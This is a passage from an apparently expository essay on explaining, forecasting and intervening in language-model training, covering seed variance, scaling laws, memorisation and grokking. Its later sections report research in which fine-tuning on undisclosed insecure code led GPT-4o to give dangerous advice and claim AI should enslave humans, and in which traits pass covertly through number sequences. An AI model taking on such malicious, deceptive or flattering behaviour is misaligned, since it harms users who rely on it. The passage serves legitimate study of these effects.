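Researchers who study small models to learn about large ones assume that size doesn't change the phenomenon. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much information about grammar and meaning a simple classifier could extract from each checkpoint, in models from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The curves for different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence for that assumption than it sounds, because curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail, and 410 million parameters is very small by current standards.

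Papers often leave their assumption about language unstated. Biderman and colleagues observe that training data, where developers have described them, are often at least 90 percent English, yet papers draw conclusions about "language models" in general. Under the Bender Rule, named after the linguist Emily Bender, researchers should state which languages they studied. The choice of language matters because models trained in exactly the same way learn some languages more easily than others.

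A claim about several architectures has to leave out whatever depends on one design. It may still be able to include the timing of broad learning phases. Van der Wal and colleagues report that these phases occur at about the same point in training in their next-token prediction models as in BERT-type models.

### Stable scores and unstable answers

Whether the seed matters depends on what researchers measure. Sellam and colleagues used their 25 BERT models to build systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy hardly depended on the seed (62.6 ± 1.2 percent). But the correlation between a system's gender bias for each occupation and the real share of men and women in that job ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, so someone with only one model could have reported almost no bias or a strong one.

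They then trained each model a little further on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The treated models ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the range before treatment, so comparing a treated model with an untreated model from another seed could have suggested that the treatment raised the correlation. Sellam and colleagues avoided this by comparing each model with its own treated version. They also compared this short treatment with training on the altered text from the beginning. The difference looked significant when they allowed only for chance in the seeds (p = 0.005), but not when they also allowed for chance in the choice of the 60 occupations (p = 0.132).

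Models with similar average scores can also give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues had ten runs at each of five model sizes, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent within a size. They also measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. A theory could therefore predict the accuracy of every run without predicting which questions a given model will get right.

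In two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, the loss spiked and test scores dropped. A researcher interested in normal learning can reasonably set these runs aside, but a developer who wants to avoid wasting a run needs to explain them. An explanation could start from the statistics of the weights, which departed from the usual sequence long before the test scores fell.

### When runs split into groups

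Suppose ten runs use the same recipe with different seeds. Two rules, A and B, fit the training data equally well, and six runs learn A while four learn B. On test questions where the rules disagree and A is correct, six models score 100 percent and four score 0. The average is 60 percent, although no model scores close to that.

Ten models that each got 60 percent of the questions right would have the same average as the split group but need a different explanation. We would want to know why the recipe produces models that only partly learn a rule. For the split group, we would want to know why runs end at one of the two rules and almost never in between, and why the chance of reaching A is what it is. Ten runs are too few to estimate that chance well. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 26 to 88 percent for six successes out of ten, and about 48 to 71 percent for 48 out of 80.

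*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports real cases of such splits. In one experiment, small language models learned to turn statements into questions. From "The cat that has eaten is asleep", an English speaker forms "Is the cat that has eaten asleep?" by moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A model might instead move the first auxiliary in the sentence, which gives "Has the cat that eaten is asleep?" The question examples in the training data fitted both rules. Zhao and colleagues trained each configuration with 80 random seeds and tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different questions. With one mix of training sentences, most six-layer models scored 100 percent and some scored 0, while three-layer models clustered around 70 percent. The average score is therefore a poor description of the six-layer models, though it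 describes the three-layer models fairly well.

Such splits may also explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Some researchers think these jumps show a new capacity at a certain size, and others think they result from all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues propose that the chance of a training run learning the ability often rises gradually with model size, while each run either succeeds or fails. In the toy case, suppose a small model has a 40 percent chance of learning A and a larger one has a 60 percent chance. A researcher who trains one of each will see a jump from 0 to 100 percent with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. They will see a drop from 100 to 0 with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, and no change otherwise.

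Zhao and colleagues tested the idea by training models of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds per size, then giving them 40-digit numbers to add. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. The one real discontinuity was at a minimum size, below which no run succeeded and at which high scores appeared abruptly. The runs still fell into groups when a continuous measure of error replaced all-or-nothing scoring, so the scoring alone did not create the groups.

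The evidence for larger models is less direct. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mix, 80 runs split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. The low group had failed to learn the answer format. The distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so it did not reveal the split. A model from the same family with 1.5 billion parameters did not split on the same mix. However, retraining a partly randomized model is not the same as training one from scratch, and nobody has trained a very large model 80 times to see whether the runs split.

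A network's design, as well as chance, can affect which rule it learns. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses. They used 18 configurations, each with five sets of starting weights and three data orders. A model could succeed in training by checking either that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that they were properly nested, because the training data contained no strings like ")(", which pass only the counting test. All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on data like their training data. On strings where the rules disagree, most fell into a counting group or a nesting group, and a few used only the first symbol.

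No one-layer model learned nesting. Models with two or three layers learned either nesting or counting, depending on their settings and seed. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, made two-layer models more likely to learn nesting but made one-layer and three-layer models more likely to count. If weight decay favours the simpler rule, then which rule is simpler must depend on the depth of the network.

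### The level at which runs agree

Researchers can often make a finding hold across runs by describing it in less detail. For example, a good model continues "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the circuits that handle this and other tasks, at many checkpoints and in models of several sizes, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. For this task, the overall algorithm stayed the same while the components that carried it out changed. Larger models used more components, and the components in a circuit could change considerably even late in training. Biderman and colleagues conclude that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" would be at the wrong level of detail, because another run may not share that feature.

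Models can, however, follow the same rule using different algorithms. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track where a string breaks the nesting rule, and models with such heads usually followed that rule. Of the models with these heads, 81 percent had a type that attends to different positions depending on how the string ends, 9 percent had a type that always attends to the violations, and 8 percent had both. Most of these models share the rule they follow, but a researcher who had studied only one of them would not have known that the rule could be implemented another way.

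Simon and colleagues want a theory to work "at the right level of resolution", which they expect to mean coarse statistics of the whole network. They compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world. Coarseness can help a description hold across training runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that maps of how sensitive a model's attention heads are to different tokens have much the same overall shape across four seeds. But a vague enough description holds for any set of models, and the average score in the toy case is a coarse statistic that hides the only interesting fact about the ten runs. It is better to use the most detailed description that still holds across the runs being studied, provided it answers the researcher's question.

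Some of the variation comes from the instruments. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. Stability varied with the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

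The language model did not change in this experiment. So if someone trains a separate autoencoder on each of two checkpoints and finds different features, they can't conclude that training replaced one set with the other. They would first need to know how much the features differ between two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint.

### A recipe or a model

A developer about to train a model needs to know the distribution of outcomes across runs, because nobody can predict which run they will get. A scientist who claims that some data or architecture leads to a behaviour needs it too. But once a company has released a model, all its users have the same run, and that run's behaviour is what matters to them, even if most other seeds would have turned out better. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins, for example, was about the models it had actually trained.

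Single runs also matter because rare outcomes are easy to miss. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes 512 agents that learned to reach a white line in a maze and differed only in their seed. In tests with two objects, one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and none of the other 511 did. If a behaviour has a 1 in 512 chance of appearing in each run, there is about a 95 percent chance that it will not appear in a set of 25 runs.

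To find out why one run turned out as it did, a researcher can repeat it with the same starting weights and a different data order, then with the same data order and different starting weights. If the outcome changes only with the starting weights, they probably explain it. If any change flips the outcome, the run was close to a boundary between outcomes, and the shortest full explanation may be a list of all its random choices. In that case, it is better to explain the distribution of outcomes across runs, including why runs come so close to the boundary.

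### Two questions about a training example

The choice between a recipe and a model is hardest in data attribution, which tries to trace a behaviour to the training examples responsible for it. Let f(D, r) be a score for some behaviour of a model trained on data D with random choices r. For an example z, the effect in one run is

e(z, r) = f(D, r) − f(D without z, r)

where the second run keeps the same starting weights and the same order for all other examples, and simply skips z. "What does this particular model owe to z?" asks for e(z, r) with the random choices that the developers' run actually had. "What would change on average if we retrained without z?" asks for the mean of e(z, r) over all the random choices they might have had.

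A model with a single weight w is enough to show how far apart the answers can be. It starts at w = 0, and each example has a target x, towards which the update moves the weight by a tenth of the distance:

w ← w + 0.1(x − w)

Let z have the target 1 and 49 other examples the target 0, and let the behaviour be the final value of w. Without z, the weight stays at 0. If z comes last, the weight ends at 0.1. If z comes first, each of the 49 later updates removes a tenth of its effect, leaving 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.0006. The average effect over all 50 positions is about 0.02, so the effect of z is about five times the average when it comes last and about a thirty-fifth of the average when it comes first. Real networks are far more complicated, but Biderman and colleagues note that later data have a larger influence in them too.

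The answers can differ even more when runs split into groups. In the earlier example, six of the ten runs learned rule A. Suppose that without z, one of those six would have learned B and one of the other four would have learned A. The split would still be six to four, so the average effect of z is zero, even though z determined which rule the model learned in two of the runs, pushing one towards A and the other towards B.

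A developer choosing data for the next model should ask about the average over training runs. Someone who wants to know why a released model repeats a false claim should ask about that model, though the answer may not hold for its successor. Biderman and colleagues, who say researchers often confuse the two settings, name methods from 2022 and 2023 that address reshuffling and retraining, and a 2025 method by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom that holds the actual run fixed. This confusion can make a good method look bad. In the one-weight model, a method that correctly reports 0.1 for the run that saw z last would seem wrong by a factor of five if someone checked it against the average over reshuffled runs.

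Neither question works well when the training data contains duplicates. If a model learns rule A as long as it sees at least one of two identical examples, then removing just one copy changes nothing, in this run or on average, but removing both would change which rule the model learns. Web text contains many near-copies, so a researcher may have to ask about groups of examples to find any effect.

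## Prediction: what a forecast of training shows

Once researchers have decided what a theory of training should explain, they can use it to predict how an unfinished run will turn out. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict beforehand what a model will do. The main exception is the loss, which developers forecast well enough to plan expensive runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. People use "prediction" for several different activities, so how much a forecast reveals about training depends on the method behind it.

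### From fitted curves to novel predictions

Suppose a developer trains ten models of increasing size and fits a curve to their final losses. The curve may pass close to every point, but she chose it after seeing all ten results, so the close fit only describes those runs and doesn't show whether the curve would predict the loss of an eleventh. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011), the statistician Galit Shmueli finds that researchers in other fields also mistake a close fit for predictive power. Many epidemiologists, for example, infer predictive power from statistics calculated on the same data they used to fit their model.

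If the developer extends the curve to a model ten times larger, she makes a forecast that can fail. She is assuming that whatever shaped the ten runs will work the same way at the new size. She could also start the large run and forecast its end from its early checkpoints. This can be more accurate, because the checkpoints come from the run she is forecasting, but by then part of what needs explaining has already happened.

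A researcher with a hypothesis about the mechanism can use it to predict the result of an experiment nobody has run. The equations for deep linear networks, for instance, also cover networks without the hidden layer. When such a prediction comes true, it supports the hypothesis about the mechanism as well as the forecast.

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that a prediction came before the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, recites them, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person names all 100 results before the first toss and is right about the first 99. Both now assert the same sequence, supported by the same 99 results, yet most of us would trust only the second person about the last toss. Maher argues that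 this is because the second person probably has a reliable method. John Maynard Keynes thought the timing itself added nothing. In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason strengthens the hypothesis.

If Keynes is right, old training runs can still provide good tests. Astronomers had observed the oddities of Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but many philosophers count them as a novel success for the theory because Einstein did not use them to construct it. Published checkpoints can likewise test a theory of training if its inventors did not build it to fit them, though it can be hard to establish what the inventors knew.

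A fit can also be good evidence in its own right. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn with an unknown share of black tickets. After many draws, the results strongly support an estimate based on them, because we already know how drawing tickets works. A developer who fits a curve to training runs knows much less about the process. The runs may determine the constants for a given type of curve, but she needs other evidence that this type will hold for much larger models.

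### Testing a theory and guiding a decision

Elliott-Graves (2020), in *The Value of Imprecise Prediction*, distinguishes between scientists' use of predictions to test theories and their use of predictions to help people intervene. According to Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, Elliott-Graves later called these "confirmatory" and "applied" prediction. Scientists judge confirmatory predictions by their accuracy and variance, and applied predictions by how useful they are, even when information and resources are scarce.

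A prediction tests a theory only if it is risky, meaning it could easily have turned out false. Precision is one source of risk. Almost any theory of training would predict that adding data lowers the loss, but a prediction of the loss to two decimal places could fail in many ways. An imprecise prediction can also be risky. In 1999 only 400 pairs of the North Island kōkako, a New Zealand bird, were left, and rats, possums and stoats all preyed on them. Predicting that removing all three predators would help carried little risk. One ecological model made the riskier prediction that controlling just rats and possums would be enough, because fewer rats would also mean fewer stoats. The model gave only rough ranges, but conservationists could act on its prediction, and there are now about 1,600 pairs.

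A forecast about training can have practical value without helping us choose between theories, and vice versa. Suppose a developer predicts from past runs that a run will fail, and stops it in time. She saves money whether or not she knows the cause, but her forecast gives little support to a theory that predicts the same failure if competing theories predict it too. Conversely, an experiment on a tiny network can settle a dispute between two theories without helping anyone plan a large run.

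### What makes a forecast count

The forecaster should write down the forecast and the method before the result is known. Otherwise she can choose, even without meaning to, whichever of several curves or measures turned out best. OpenAI registered a forecast of GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems before training had finished, as its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes.

She also needs to state a margin of error in advance. A forecast of 60 percent accuracy, give or take 20 points, will nearly always succeed, so it is a weak test. The margin should allow for differences between seeds. When runs split into groups, she should forecast the chance of each group rather than an average. In the earlier example, where six of ten runs learned rule A, the best forecast for a new run is a 60 percent chance of A.

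One run can hardly test such a forecast. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the run learns A and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is 60 percent, a forecaster who says 60 percent has an average error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while one who knows nothing and says 50 percent has an error of 0.25. Because the difference is only 0.01, it takes many runs to tell the two forecasters apart.

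That second forecaster is a baseline, a simple rival that a serious forecast should beat. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024) applies this test to models of interacting species. The paper fits the models to the first 18 measurements of each experiment, forecasts the populations at the end, and compares the forecasts with those of a plainly false null model. It argues that a useful model should beat the null model easily. For training, a fair baseline might be that the next model will have the same bias as the last one, or that a benchmark score will rise by as much as it did last time.

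The test conditions also need to differ from the earlier runs in a way that matters. If a researcher fits a formula to 20 runs and tests it on a twenty-first with a different seed, success shows that the formula is stable. A test with different data or a different architecture could reveal whether the formula depends on something that all 20 runs had in common. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to finished models in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, where they argue that a good account of a model's internals should help people predict which inputs will make the model fail before anyone sees it fail.

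### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known forecast in the field comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitted the scaling law

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

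Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

= 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163

or about 1.94. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but had trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is about 1.99, although the two models took similar amounts of computing. The formula therefore implied that developers were making their models too large and giving them too little text. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on most tasks. This was a risky applied prediction, since a scaling law that OpenAI had published in 2020 recommended putting most of any extra computing into larger models.

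We can derive the best balance from the formula. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. If C is fixed, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and substituting D = C/(6N) shows that the best N grows in proportion to C^a, where

a = β/(α + β)

If a is 0.5, parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, disputed the fit. They refitted the formula to 240 data points reconstructed from the published graphs. The new values of E and β differed significantly from the published ones, while those of A, B and α did not. Their estimate of a was 0.513 instead of 0.454. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the recommended increase is 10.6 times for parameters and 9.4 times for tokens under the refitted formula, compared with 8.1 and 12.4 times under the published one.

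The refit actually agrees better with the advice to scale both equally, which Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached by two other methods. But it changes the reasons the formula gives for Chinchilla's loss:

| For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that would always remain (E) | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Cost of limited model size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
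| Cost of limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted gain from doubling the data | 0.029 | 0.017 |

The two predictions of the loss differ by only 0.04, but in the published fit a shortage of data accounts for more than twice as much of the loss as in the other. Someone who checked only the total could easily miss this disagreement. Rounding also affects the comparison. Replacing the exponent 0.28 with the more exact published value of 0.2849 lowers the data term from 0.163 to 0.142, a drop of over half the gap between the two totals.

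The stated uncertainty was also wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval for a that was only about 0.001 wide. To estimate the interval, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 4,000 random samples, each of 240 points drawn with repeats allowed from their 240 data points, and measured how much the constants varied. They concluded that an interval as narrow as the original would have required over 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated this procedure with another reconstruction of the data and found an interval about 0.045 wide. It also suggests that the error may have been innocent, because the narrow interval reappears if the software starts each refit from the finished solution instead of searching afresh.

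The search matters because no formula gives the best constants directly. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the original procedure, which starts from each of 4,500 points on a grid of possible values, improves each one step by step, and keeps the result with the smallest error. The procedure measures error on the logarithm of the loss, in a way that limits the influence of outliers. A problem in any of these steps can produce a curve that looks good on a graph but has inaccurate constants.

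Simon and colleagues class scaling laws with the empirical laws of physics, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the orbits before Newton explained them. This seems fair. A scaling law gives approximate answers about model size and data, but it does not explain why its exponents have the values they do. That is left for a theory to explain, and there are several competing derivations.

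### From loss to abilities

Developers care about the loss mainly because models with a lower loss tend to be more useful. But a model's average loss can fall without the model getting better at a particular task. To forecast performance on a task, researchers also need to know how the score on that task varies with the loss.

Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho tested how often that relationship is regular in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reanalysed existing results on 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, as the loss fell, scores got worse, jumped suddenly, moved up and down, or followed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setting could also change the pattern completely. So even if a paper correctly reports a regular relationship on a few tasks, it may not hold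 on others.

Forecasters have had more success when they choose a measure that changes gradually. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast the logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty. The forecasts were mostly good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest level. The forecasts met the condition of advance registration, though only for problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

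In 2024, Meta made its forecast for the Llama 3 models in two steps. It used small models to forecast how much probability the large one would assign to the correct answers of a science test, then converted this into a percentage of correct answers using a curve fitted to small and older models. The curve is S-shaped, so the score may improve little for a long time while the probability rises steadily. Meta's forecast covered a ten-thousandfold increase in computing and was only slightly too low. In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (2025), Yangyi Chen and colleagues also forecast the loss first and the scores second. Using models of up to 3 billion parameters, they came within about 5 percent for a model with 7 billion and 10 percent for one with 13 billion. This improved on a reasonable baseline, which was to forecast the scores directly from the amount of computing.

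These results don't contradict those of Lourie and colleagues, because whether a task is predictable can depend on how performance is measured. But they don't show how to tell in advance which tasks will be predictable. When single runs succeed or fail outright, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, even with a perfect forecast of the average, a developer could not know whether her one expensive run would succeed.

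### Which texts a model will memorise

In the 2023 paper that introduced the Pythia models, Stella Biderman and her colleagues hypothesised that a model would be more likely to memorise text it had seen late in training, because less training remained to overwrite it. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 32. The models were no more likely to reproduce passages from late in training than early ones.

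Pietro Lesci and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), using difference-in-differences, a method from economics. A model gets better at predicting any text as training goes on, so a better prediction of a passage doesn't prove that the model has memorised it. Suppose the average log-probability of a batch rises from −3.0 to −2.6 when the model trains on it, while that of comparable text the model hasn't yet seen rises from −3.0 to −2.8. General improvement explains 0.2 of the rise, and training on that batch explains the other 0.2. With this measure, Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation in Pythia models did depend on the order of the data, and also on the learning rate. Its course was similar enough across model sizes that they could use small models to forecast it in larger ones.

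In 2026 Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues confirmed the effect of order while looking for a way to detect whether someone had secretly built a product on another developer's model. If a model assigns higher probability to text from late in training, its probabilities for training passages should correlate with the order of those passages in training. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model's probabilities should correlate with that order only by chance. The researchers tested more than 40 models that other people had derived from Pythia and Olmo models. In all but six cases, the chance of so strong a correlation in an unrelated model was at most about one in 100 million.

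Biderman and colleagues present this history as a model of good science, because the hypothesis came before the experiments and a null result led to better methods. But a researcher who keeps changing methods until a favourite hypothesis succeeds will often succeed by luck. The later work avoids this risk because other teams used different measures, and because random shuffling lets researchers calculate the probability of a false alarm. The null result may have been correct for what it measured. Models usually need to be trained on a text repeatedly before they can reproduce it word for word, and the copies of a repeated text are scattered through the training data, so the position of any one copy may matter little.

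Recency can't be the whole explanation either. Sunny Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that models take in new sequences most readily about 10 to 20 percent of the way through training, although they have more unused capacity before that. Biderman and colleagues suggest that very early models haven't learned enough language to store a passage, and that later in training a passage has to share the remaining capacity with other data. No current theory combines these factors into one forecast.

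Forecasting which sequences a model will memorise is also much harder than forecasting how many. In another 2023 paper, Stella Biderman and colleagues tried to identify these sequences without fully training the model. They found that early checkpoints of the large model were better guides than smaller models that had finished training, but judged the method insufficient. Its most serious errors are the memorised sequences it fails to identify, because a developer who wants to protect private data needs to know about nearly every sequence at risk. The problem remains open, so a developer can know the expected rate of memorisation and still be unable to say whether the model will recite a particular person's address.

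### Predictions from a theory of grokking

Some small networks memorise their training examples but do badly on new ones, then suddenly begin to answer new examples correctly after much more training. Researchers call this grokking. It is a good test for theories of training because the loss on the training examples is close to zero long before the change.

In *Explaining Grokking through Circuit Efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed that two circuits compete in such a network. One memorises the answers and the other computes them by a general method. The memorising circuit forms faster, but the general one is more efficient because it needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers. Weight decay favours smaller weights, and over time the network can reduce its weights while keeping its training loss low by shifting from memorising to computing.

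The theory implies something that the original observations do not suggest, which is that there must be a critical number of training examples at which memorising and the general method are equally efficient. A memorising circuit has to store more when there are more examples, while the general method stays the same. Suppose, to simplify, that memorising takes one unit of weight per example and the general method takes 2,000 units in total. Memorising is then more efficient with 1,000 examples, the general method is more efficient with 3,000, and the critical number is 2,000.

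Varma and colleagues used this idea to predict two new effects. A network that has already grokked should go back to memorising, and lose its ability to answer new examples, if training continues on fewer examples than the critical number. They called this ungrokking. Near the critical number, where neither circuit has a clear advantage, a network might improve late but only partly, which they called semi-grokking. They then found both effects in small transformers that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113.

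Ungrokking is hard to explain as ordinary forgetting, in which a network loses old material while training on something new, because the smaller set of examples came from the original one and contained nothing new. The theory also predicted that the loss of ability would set in sharply around the critical size, and that the strength of weight decay would not affect the network's final performance, as long as there was some. The experiments supported both predictions, which ordinary forgetting gives no reason to expect.

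These are among the clearest confirmatory predictions in research on training. They were specific, followed from a proposed mechanism, and concerned effects that were unknown at the time. As applied predictions, they are of little use so far, because adding numbers modulo 113 doesn't require a large model, and there is no simple way to measure how efficient two competing circuits in a language model would be before training it. The results also don't rule out every other account of grokking, since a different theory could imply the same effects.

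### A result that experts did not expect

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported an effect of training that they had not forecast. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they briefly trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to requests for code. The assistant's code contained security flaws, which it did not disclose to the user. The examples were all about programming, yet when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model open questions on other subjects, its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

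In a control experiment, the researchers trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone was not enough to produce the effect. The apparent intention behind the code also mattered, though researchers still disagree about what changes inside the model.

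Before publication, the team surveyed experts about what they expected, and the result surprised the experts. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) cites the survey as evidence of serious gaps in our understanding of how models learn their values. The survey is useful evidence because the result was easy to explain afterwards. For example, a model trained to deceive programmers may well have learned to play a malicious character. Without a record of what people had expected, we could easily believe the field had known this all along. But because the survey measures only what experts believed, it can't rule out that an existing theory implied the result. It shows only that the experts hadn't drawn that conclusion with any confidence.

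Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. A researcher who saw a narrow set of harmful examples would now expect broad effects, which is practical progress. But this forecast rests mostly on analogy with earlier cases. It gives no numerical estimate for a new dataset and no clear boundary beyond which the effect should not appear.

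### Forecasting behaviour from the data

A better forecast would use the fine-tuning data to predict, before any training, which traits the model will acquire. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues developed a method for this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They took a trait such as flattery, had a model write some answers that showed it and some that did not, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The result is a direction v in the model's activations associated with the trait.

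To examine a new dataset, they compared each training response y with the response y′ that the unchanged model would have given to the same prompt x. If a(x, y) stands for the average activations over a response, and v has length 1, the score of the dataset is the average of

[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

over all examples. The dot product measures how far the training response lies from the model's own response in the direction of the trait. Subtracting the model's own response is important, because a flattering example will change little in a model that already flatters to the same degree.

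In experiments on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, datasets with higher scores for malice, flattery or invented facts generally produced models that showed more of that trait. The method also flagged individual examples in real conversations that a language model had not marked as problematic when asked to judge them, which matters because reading the data is the obvious baseline. The forecast uses a quantity inside the model that is plausibly connected with the outcome, so it is more than a curve fitted to past runs. However, the method can only test for traits that someone has already named. A developer who had never thought of emergent misalignment might not have tested programming examples for malice.

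Another experiment from 2025 shows why the data alone may not be enough to forecast the result of training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it produce sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on only the filtered numbers. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect usually disappeared when the two models started from different base models. The researchers also proved that if two networks share their starting weights, a small enough training step on the first network's outputs cannot move the second away from the first, whatever the outputs are about. The proof covers only one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many large ones, but it helps explain why the same numbers can change the preferences of one model and not another.

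## Intervention: testing causes and redirecting a run

Researchers can forecast a behaviour without changing the training run. To find out whether a factor in the run causes the behaviour, they have to change that factor and compare the outcome with that of an unchanged run.

People intervene on training either to test a cause or to correct a run that is going wrong. A researcher testing a cause might check whether an early structure in the network makes a later ability possible, and the experiment can succeed even if the resulting model is useless. A developer correcting a run can change the data, the learning rate and the objective all at once. If the fault disappears, the correction has succeeded, even though the developer won't know which change fixed it. Biderman and colleagues have correction in mind when they name intervening as one of their three abilities, but much of the evidence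 they cite comes from experiments that test causes.

### What a clean test requires

Woodward's account of explanation depends on what counts as an intervention. In *Making Things Happen* he sets four conditions, and training can break each of them:

- The intervention must change the suspected cause. A developer who deletes every text on some topic may leave enough paraphrases for the model to learn the same thing.
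- It must take control of the suspected cause, so that nothing else still determines it. A penalty in the loss only pushes against a structure, and the network may build it anyway if it improves predictions enough.
- It must affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. This is the hardest condition to meet, because every weight learns from the same loss. A change to the data or the objective alters the updates to all the weights, and every later update starts from the altered weights.
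- It must be independent of other causes of the outcome. If the changed run also has a different seed, the seed may explain the result. If a developer intervenes whenever the loss spikes, he will take credit for runs that would have recovered by themselves.

Changing one thing in a training run always changes others. Researchers therefore often add a control run that disturbs training by the same amount but lacks the change they want to test, like a placebo in a drug trial.

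### Swapping pronouns late in training

One way to keep most things equal is to repeat part of a run. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) could do this in *Pythia* because they had recorded the exact order of their training data. They restarted four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint with 7 percent of training (21 billion tokens) left. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21 percent. Comparing models trained on two different datasets would not have separated the effect of the pronouns from the effects of any other differences between them.

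They measured bias with WinoBias, a test that asks which pronoun goes with a person in a given job, and recorded how often each model preferred the stereotyped one. This rate fell in every model, and the largest model came to prefer the pronoun that went against the stereotype. Bias also fell on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, but its scores fluctuated during training, and they left open whether the models or the test caused this. The models' ability to predict other text hardly changed.

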